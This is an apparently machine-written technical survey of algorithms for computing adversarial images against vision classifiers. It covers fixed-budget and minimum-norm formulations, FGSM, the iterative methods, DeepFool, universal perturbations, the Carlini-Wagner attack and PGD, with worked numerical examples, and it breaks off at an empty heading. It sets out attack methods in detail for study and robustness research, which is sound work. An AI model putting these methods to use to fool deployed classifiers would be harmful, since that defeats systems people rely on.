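# Algorithms for generating adversarial images and patches, and why new ones appear so fast

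## The optimisation problem that an attack solves

An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make a computer vision model answer wrongly. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, can be too faint for a person to notice. In the usual illustration, which appears in Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, a model labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a speckled pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, changes the label to "airliner" with 99% confidence. The pattern looks like random noise, but an algorithm computed it to change the label. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, Biggio and colleagues published similar work the same year, and the slides trace earlier studies back to 2004.

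Researchers have since written many algorithms for computing such patterns. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers more than a hundred of a single type. Most attack algorithms solve one of two versions of the same optimisation problem. They differ mainly in how much of the model the attacker can see and what kind of change to the image the attacker allows.

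### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale picture of h by w pixels is a vector of hw brightness values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales these values to lie between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so an input of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, contains 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255. Papers often state the size of a perturbation in that unit.

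The classifier turns this vector x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A loss function L measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

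Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. As Mądry and Kolter point out, the network is differentiable in its input as well as in its weights. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, can therefore also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient is a vector with one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises slightly.

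### The two formulations

An attacker wants a large error from a small change, and these two aims conflict. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, write them as one problem with two objectives and sort attacks by the objective that each turns into a limit. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the perturbation δ and seeks the greatest error:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

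Here f is the model, d is the number of pixel values, ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation δ, and ε is the budget. The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. A common budget lets each value change by up to 8/255. Wang and colleagues use 16/255 for attacks that have to work on a model the attacker has never had access to.

In a minimum-norm attack the error becomes the condition and the size becomes the thing to reduce. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state it as follows, with f_c for the logit of class c:

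minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The result is the distance from this image to the nearest one that the model gets wrong. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, lists another variant, the regularised attack, which combines size and error in a weighted sum instead of setting an explicit limit on either.

Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for a wrong class t chosen in advance. Its fixed-budget form minimises the loss for t, and its minimum-norm form requires the logit of t to be at least as high as every other. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, and how much harder depends on t. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Wang and colleagues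 give untargeted attacks 10 iterations and targeted ones 300.

### Four ways to measure a change

For p of 1 or more, the ℓp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Four cases matter in this field:

- ℓ0 counts the entries that change. It is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but the literature treats it as one. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, so that a change to any of the three colours counts once.
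- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length. It stays small when many pixels change by very little.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, with no limit on how many pixels change.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human vision well; they adopted three of the four because earlier work had. The constraint also doesn't have to be a norm. Mądry and Kolter list rotations and shifts among the changes one might allow, and an adversarial patch comes from limiting which pixels may change instead of how much they change.

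### A linear classifier worked through

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Take a classifier that sees four pixels and computes

f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 0.4

The classifier outputs "cat" if f is positive and "dog" if f is negative. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a score of 2.4 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2, so it is classified as a cat with a margin of 2. The gradient of the score with respect to the image is the weight vector w = (4, −2, 1, 1) for every image. To reach the boundary between the classes, the attacker needs a perturbation δ with w·δ = −2.

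Chan finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation with Hölder's inequality, which also covers the other norms: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore have a size of at least 2/‖w‖_q, and one that reaches it with exactly that size is the smallest possible.

For ℓ∞, the matching q is 1. The absolute weights add up to 8, so the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, and the attacker attains it by moving every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. For ℓ2, q is 2. The weight vector has length √22, so the bound is 2/√22, or about 0.43, and the attacker attains it with the change −(2/22)w, which is proportional to the weights. This change is the perpendicular from the image to the boundary, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds its attack on neural networks from this closed form. For ℓ1, q is infinite and only the largest weight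 matters. The bound is 2/4 = 0.5, and the whole change falls on the first pixel, which has that weight.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| ℓ2 | (−0.36, +0.18, −0.09, −0.09) | 4 | 0.73 | **0.43** | 0.36 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.50, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same model, image and margin, but the choice of norm determines which pixels change. All three perturbations end exactly on the boundary, so a real attack has to go slightly further to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen their perturbations by 2%.

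The condition on valid pixel values can change the answer. If the first pixel had started at 0.3, with the same margin of 2, it could fall only to 0, which would lower the score by 1.2. The second pixel would have to rise by 0.4 to lower the score by the remaining 0.8, and the ℓ1 norm of the change would be 0.7 instead of 0.5.

For the fixed-budget version, Chan (2020) shows that the most harmful change under an ℓ∞ budget of ε is −ε·sign(w), which here lowers the score by 8ε. A budget of 0.1 leaves the score at 1.2 and the label unchanged, while any budget above 0.25 flips the label. The two formulations therefore give the same direction and differ only in the length of the step. The fast gradient sign method applies the same step to a neural network, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. Lecture notes from MIT explain that such a small step can have a large effect because it shifts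 the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which usually grows with the number of inputs. If a linear model had 150,528 inputs with weights of ±0.01, a change of 1/255 per value, the smallest an image file can hold, would move its score by 5.9.

In the four-pixel model, the ℓ1 attack puts the whole change on one pixel because nothing limits the change to each pixel. A cap of 0.25 per pixel would double the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, from 0.5 to 1. Real networks are less sensitive to such a cap. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to any single value and reran three ℓ1 attacks on standard image classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success, while the typical peak change fell by 80%. Large networks seem to have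 many input values that are nearly as useful to the attacker as the best one, although the results varied more on models trained to resist attack. The cap also had to apply during the search. Clipping finished perturbations lost up to 88 percentage points of success compared with attacks that could redistribute the change.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The linear problem has an exact solution because the score is linear and the set of allowed perturbations is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In such a problem, a search that can no longer improve by small steps has found the best answer. A neural network's score is not linear, because the network applies a non-linear function between its layers, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the fixed-budget problem, the allowed set is still convex for ℓ1, ℓ2 and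 ℓ∞, but the loss can have many separate peaks, and an attack that climbs one may miss a higher one. In the minimum-norm problem, the size of δ is convex for the same norms, but the set of wrongly classified images can be curved or split into several pieces. Rewriting one form as the other does not help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), which deals with proving a network safe, moves the network from the objective into the constraints and finds the problem non-convex either way.

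Better search algorithms cannot remove the difficulty in general. For the ℓ∞ case, *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) explains that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network sends any point in a given box of inputs into a given region of outputs. NP-hard means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable on every such problem as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Approximating the smallest ℓ1 distance is also hard. According to a theorem in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

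A successful attack therefore proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, because anyone can run the model on the altered picture and check, but a failed attack may mean either that none exists within the budget or that the search missed it. In the minimum-norm form, the distance that an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof. One common approach, used in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (2020), is to enclose everything the network could compute in a larger convex set and show that even this set contains no wrong answer.

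Carlini and Wagner gave an early warning that a defence may be weak even when attacks on it fail. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their own attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images. Ten years later, Scionis and colleagues make the same complaint about the standard test suite. They argue that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that there is no way to tell which from the suite.

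### Measures of success

Cinà and colleagues define the attack success rate at budget ε as the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example of size ε or less. Robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly, is one minus that rate. This holds only if images that the model gets wrong without any attack count as successes at distance zero. Shirian and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so one minus their rate is the share of those images that the model still gets right, not the share of all images. On a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, an attack that succeeds on 60% of the correctly classified images leaves a robust accuracy of 36%, not 40%.

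Papers on minimum-norm attacks often give the median perturbation size instead, which is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The distances from a single run also give robust accuracy at every budget, as a curve that starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that would succeed, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it. Comparing attacks also requires a common measure of computation. Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the model as one query and allow every attack at most 2,000 queries.

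### What the attacker can see

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model and can compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner defend this as a cautious assumption, partly because an attacker without access can train a substitute and attack that. Black-box attacks don't use the target's gradients. A score-based attack uses the scores that the model returns for each image. A decision-based attack uses only the model's decision. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the attacker only the top label, as an online service might return it, with no access to probabilities, weights or gradients. At the start, such an attacker can't tell which small changes to the image would help. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) explains that these attacks usually begin with an image that the model already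 gets wrong and then reduce its distance to the original, which is another way to approach the minimum-norm problem. A transfer attack can compute the perturbation without querying the target. It solves the problem on a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds, and relies on the target making the same mistake.

The main families of attack combine these levels of access with different forms of perturbation. Many published attacks belong to two families.

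| Family | Access the attacker needs | Usual form of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | White-box | Faint change across the image, measured in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 |
| Few-pixel attacks | White-box, or queries to the target | Strong change to a few pixels, measured in ℓ0 or encouraged by ℓ1 |
| Transfer attacks | A surrogate model | Faint change across the image, usually under an ℓ∞ budget |
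| Patch attacks | White-box or a surrogate, sometimes queries | Visible, confined region with any valid pixel values |
| Query-only attacks | The target's scores or its final label | Usually a faint change, measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Generative attacks | White-box or a surrogate, typically while training the generator | Output of a trained network: a perturbation or a whole image |

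## 2013–2016: the first gradient attacks

Spammers and malware writers had a reason to fool classifiers well before deep learning, and the first general gradient attack came from computer security. Earlier methods worked only on linear classifiers and a few related types. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave one for any classifier with a differentiable score. Their classifier computes a score g, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker solves a fixed-budget problem:

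minimise g(x + δ) over δ, subject to d(x, x + δ) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance measure that suits the application. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible because a defender could shift the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just crossed the boundary. The algorithm computes the gradient of g at the current point and takes a step of fixed length in the opposite direction. If the result is further than d_max from the original, the algorithm moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. It stops when the score no longer falls.

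Biggio and colleagues illustrated their attack on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images. The SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7, although it barely looked like one. The main test used malicious PDF files, which the detector recognised by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them. Adding 5 to 10 almost always got a file past a linear SVM. The attack raised the keyword count with the largest weight to its cap, then moved to the next, much like the ℓ1 attack on the four-pixel classifier.

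Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but this had little to do with security. The networks passed their final score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g), where g is the sigmoid's output. When g is 0.9999, the factor is about 0.0001 and the descent hardly moves. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the objective that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones. This got the descent moving, and the attack evaded the networks far more often.

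### Szegedy's attack with L-BFGS

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a deep image classifier output a chosen wrong class t. A condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a penalty. In the form in which Carlini and Wagner restate it, the attack solves

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

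The constant c sets how heavily the attack penalises a larger perturbation. If c is too high, δ stays too small to change the label, and if it is too low, δ changes the label but is larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries a series of values, and for each one it runs L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The resulting images were nearly identical to the originals, and networks other than the one attacked also misclassified many of them, a property now known as transferability.

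The attack was slow because every value of c requires a complete minimisation, with many passes through the network. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed it on a laptop, it took more than 4 seconds per image on a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At 50 seconds each, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take 29 days. Szegedy and colleagues had proposed adding adversarial examples to the training data to make networks more robust, but according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), L-BFGS made this almost impossible for large datasets.

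### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, and engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The first explanations had instead blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, perhaps together with overfitting. On that view, adversarial examples would lie in tiny pockets scattered among correctly classified images.

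If a network is close to linear around an image, a first-order approximation predicts how its loss will change:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x

This is the linear fixed-budget problem again, with g in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget the sum is largest when every δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

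x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The method needs only one gradient. As with the linear classifier, its effect grows with the number of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues put the total shift in the score at εmn for n inputs and weights of average size m. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size m, a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically shifts the score by about εm√n. The computed pattern therefore shifts it √n times as much, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

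Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of model:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

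Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. A change that large is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method could change a network's answer with a perturbation too small for people to notice.

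The RBF network had almost no confidence in its mistakes. This fits the linear account, because its units respond only near a learned centre and so don't extrapolate in straight lines. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image steadily along the attack direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, which also fits the linear account, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Neither result shows that linearity is the whole cause, and Goodfellow and colleagues concede that it doesn't explain every mistake their networks shared.

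### Taking many small steps

The linear approximation becomes less accurate over longer distances. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports tests of the fast method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a Google classifier. Letting each pixel change by up to 2 on the 0–255 scale halved the accuracy, but raising the limit to 32 reduced it hardly any further. The gradient at the original image gives the slope only at that point, and a long step can go beyond the region where that slope is still accurate.

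Their remedy, the basic iterative method, recomputes the gradient along the way:

1. Start from the original image, with pixel values from 0 to 255.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by 1 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip every value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. With a budget of 8, a value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108.
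4. Return to step 2 until the set number of steps is complete: the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 for a budget of 16.

If the sign of the gradient at a pixel flips after a few steps, later steps undo the earlier changes to that pixel, a correction that a single-step attack can't make.

Kurakin and colleagues also built a targeted version, because ImageNet contains many similar classes and an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Their target was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and they moved the image towards it by subtracting the sign of the gradient of that class's loss. On random samples of about 100 images with a budget of 16, the model still classified 36% correctly under the fast method, 28% under the basic iterative method and 1% under the least-likely-class method. The 99% misclassified under the least-likely-class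 method did not necessarily receive the target label.

The finer perturbations were more fragile. When Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images and photographed them with a phone, the classifier's accuracy rose from 1% to 60% on images made with the least-likely-class method, but stayed at 36% on those made with the fast method.

### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Both of Kurakin's iterative methods keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. It treats the network as linear around the current image and takes the perpendicular step to the decision boundary. Because the linear approximation is inexact, it then repeats the calculation from the new point.

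Suppose the model currently outputs class c. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the gap between the logits, f_k − f_c, and the gradient of that gap, w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_c. In the linear approximation, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with class k is |f_k − f_c| / ‖w_k‖₂. The algorithm picks the class l with the shortest distance and takes the step

r = (|f_l − f_c| / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l

The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest logit. If class A trails by 2 and its gap has a gradient of length 1, its boundary is 2 away. If class B trails by 3 but its gap has a gradient of length 3, its boundary is 1 away, so DeepFool moves toward B. It repeats the step until the label changes, and it usually needed fewer than three rounds. For ℓ∞, the algorithm divides by the ℓ1 norm of w_k instead and moves along the sign of w_l, so each step resembles the fast method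 with a calculated length.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured perturbations as a fraction of the size of the image:

| Network | DeepFool, ℓ2 | Fast method, ℓ2 | L-BFGS, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | Fast method, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
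| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – | – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – | – |

The ℓ2 columns overstate DeepFool's advantage over the fast method, which is designed for ℓ∞. The fast method's perturbations were four or five times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2, but only two to three times as large in ℓ∞. Even the ℓ∞ comparison is uneven, because the fast method used one ε for the whole dataset, chosen so that 90% of images were misclassified, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer, and there DeepFool's advantage was mainly speed. On the MNIST LeNet, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, against more than 4,000 for L-BFGS and 20 for the fast method. DeepFool is greedy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the true minimum, and it can't target a chosen class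 because it always moves toward the nearest boundary.

The saliency-map attack, from the same years, also used gradients, but to choose a few pixels to change.

### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single δ that would change the label of most images. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding δ doesn't already change the current image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that would carry the image across a boundary, and the algorithm adds it to δ. The algorithm then projects δ back into the budget, which may undo some of the progress on earlier images. It makes several passes through the set until δ fools the desired share of images.

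"Universal adversarial perturbations" searched for a single perturbation δ using 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, then tested it on the 50,000 validation images, which it had not used in the search. On the 0–255 scale, the paper limited δ to a norm of 10 in ℓ∞ or 2,000 in ℓ2. An average image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000.

| Network | Labels changed, ℓ2 | Labels changed, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
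| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These fooling rates count every changed label, even on images the network had already misclassified, so they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense. Still, on CaffeNet the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random vector with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10%. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

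A single vector can fool a network on many images much more often than random noise does, partly because the boundaries near different images face in related directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest path to the boundary for many images and found that most of these paths lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random vector built from the 100 main directions fooled the network on 38% of a separate set of images. The rest of the effect comes from the algorithm's search for the best combination of directions.

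Later versions did not need the training images. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a method by Mopuri and colleagues that looks for the perturbation that produces the strongest average activation across several layers of the network.

### Defences that had faced only weak attacks

The fast method made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and to fast-method examples, which they recomputed as the network changed. Its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested the defence only with the attack used in training, and one of their results suggests that this attack failed to find some of the network's errors. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of examples computed on an ordinary network. An attack that uses the defended network's own gradients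 should do at least as well, but the fast method reached only 17.9%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the problem more directly when they trained the CIFAR-10 Network in Network on fast-method examples and measured its robustness with both the fast method and DeepFool. The fast method exaggerated the improvement and did not show that robustness had fallen after the first pass through the data. In other runs, training on fast-method examples reduced robustness as measured by DeepFool, while training on DeepFool's smaller perturbations raised it by about 50% on the MNIST networks. That gain may also be exaggerated, because DeepFool was used both to generate the training examples and to measure the result.

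Training against universal perturbations helped only a little. After five extra passes through the training data, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of VGG-F's labels, down from 93.7%, and after a second round of training the rate was 80.0%. This test was stricter because the attack computed a new perturbation for each retrained network. A defence that only flattened the gradients could still pass a test that used a gradient attack, as the neural networks in Biggio's malware experiment had done by accident.

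## 2016–2021: penalty, projection and minimum-distance methods

Defensive distillation seemed to stop nearly all attacks until Carlini and Wagner broke it in the summer of 2016. Like the L-BFGS attack by Szegedy and colleagues, their attack minimises a weighted sum of perturbation size and error, but it uses a different error term and optimiser and handles pixel limits differently.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

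The attack aims for a chosen wrong class t. Its ℓ2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

where h(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ ) and fᵢ is the logit of class i. With κ at its usual value of 0, h is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. If the strongest other class has a logit of 5 and the target has 2, h is 3. Once the target leads, h stays at 0 and the descent only reduces the size of δ. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by that amount.

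Carlini and Wagner compared seven error terms on MNIST. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always reached the target, but with a mean distortion of 4.35 for random target classes, against 3.47 for the logit difference. Three terms computed from probabilities failed on about half of the targets. Gradients of terms based on probabilities vary too much during the search. The average gradient of the cross-entropy term was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. If the weight c on the error term is large enough to start the descent, it is far too large later, when the error term outweighs the penalty on the size of the change. The logit of the target class rises almost linearly between the two images, so a single c can work throughout.

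The pixel limits need separate treatment. Clipping the image after every step confuses optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it moves the image without their knowledge of the change. Carlini and Wagner avoid this with a change of variable. They search over an unrestricted vector w and set

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. An entry of 0 in w gives a pixel value of 0.5, 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. With the better error terms, using tanh made little difference to the size of the perturbations. Plain gradient descent, descent with momentum and Adam, which adapts the step for each variable, found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster.

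The attack then has to choose a value for c. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of error terms, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 steps per value, or 200,000 steps per image. The attack then rounds the pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until it is.

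The ℓ∞ version needed a different size term. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent lowers that entry while another grows past it, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner penalise every entry above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess. Whenever all entries fall below τ, they reduce τ by a tenth and continue. On ImageNet, the resulting attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

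On ImageNet, the untargeted version of the ℓ2 attack needed a mean perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. But it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ℓ2 attacks.

### Why defensive distillation had seemed to work

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape, the second on the probabilities the first outputs. During training, both divide their logits by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. Training compensates for this division by making the second network's logits about T times larger. After training, T returns to 1 but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

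Logits of that size push the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds the other probabilities, and the gradient, to 0. L-BFGS and DeepFool then had no gradient to follow. The sigmoid in Biggio's malware classifiers had caused the same problem. A month earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had shown in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that repairing a standard attack was enough to defeat defensive distillation. They shrank the inputs to the softmax, made two other minor changes, and reached the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

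The new attack worked directly on logits and needed no such repair. It succeeded on every image, although distillation raised the mean ℓ2 distance for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no protection, which seems a little strong for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Their better evidence came from MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the success rate of the older saliency-map attack fell rapidly, but the distance found by the new attack was practically uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Higher temperatures made the older attacks fail without moving the decision boundary away from the images.

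Dividing the logits by T should also have made the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, but the method still failed, for reasons that remained unexplained.

### Projected gradient descent

An attack that takes thousands of steps is too slow for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the fixed-budget problem and put it inside the training problem:

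minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no attack within the budget can succeed on it. In practice an attack only estimates that maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as the estimate.

Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues with a random start. It first adds a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and then repeats the step

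xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips every value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.

### Two steps by hand

Take the four-pixel image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) again, now with a made-up classifier that is not linear:

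s(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 40(x₃ − 0.5)(x₄ − 0.5) − 0.6

The classifier outputs "cat" when s is positive and "dog" when s is negative. If s is the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit, the cross-entropy loss for "cat" is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as s falls. In this example, the perturbation budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.06.

| Stage | Pixel values | Gradient of s | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | (4, −2, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.37 |
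| Random start | (0.59, 0.47, 0.59, 0.52) | (4, −2, 0.8, 3.6) | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| After step 1 | (0.53, 0.53, 0.53, 0.46) | (4, −2, −1.6, 1.2) | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| After step 2 | (0.50, 0.59, 0.59, 0.40) | (4, −2, −4, 3.6) | −0.14 | 0.77 |

The random start happens to make the image slightly more cat-like. Step 1 moves each pixel by 0.06 against the sign of its gradient. This moves the fourth pixel below 0.5, which reverses the sign of the third pixel's gradient, so step 2 raises the third pixel after step 1 lowered it. Step 2 also lowers the first pixel to 0.47, but the budget's lower limit for that pixel is 0.50, so the projection sets it back to 0.50, and the label is now "dog".

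The fast gradient sign method fails on this image. At the original image, the gradients of the third and fourth pixels are 0, so the method changes only the first two and leaves s at 0.2. More steps would not help, because those two gradients stay at 0 until one of those pixels changes. The example also has two best answers, both giving s = −0.2. Both lower the first pixel and raise the second by 0.1, but one raises the third and lowers the fourth, while the other does the reverse.

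### A strong first-order attack

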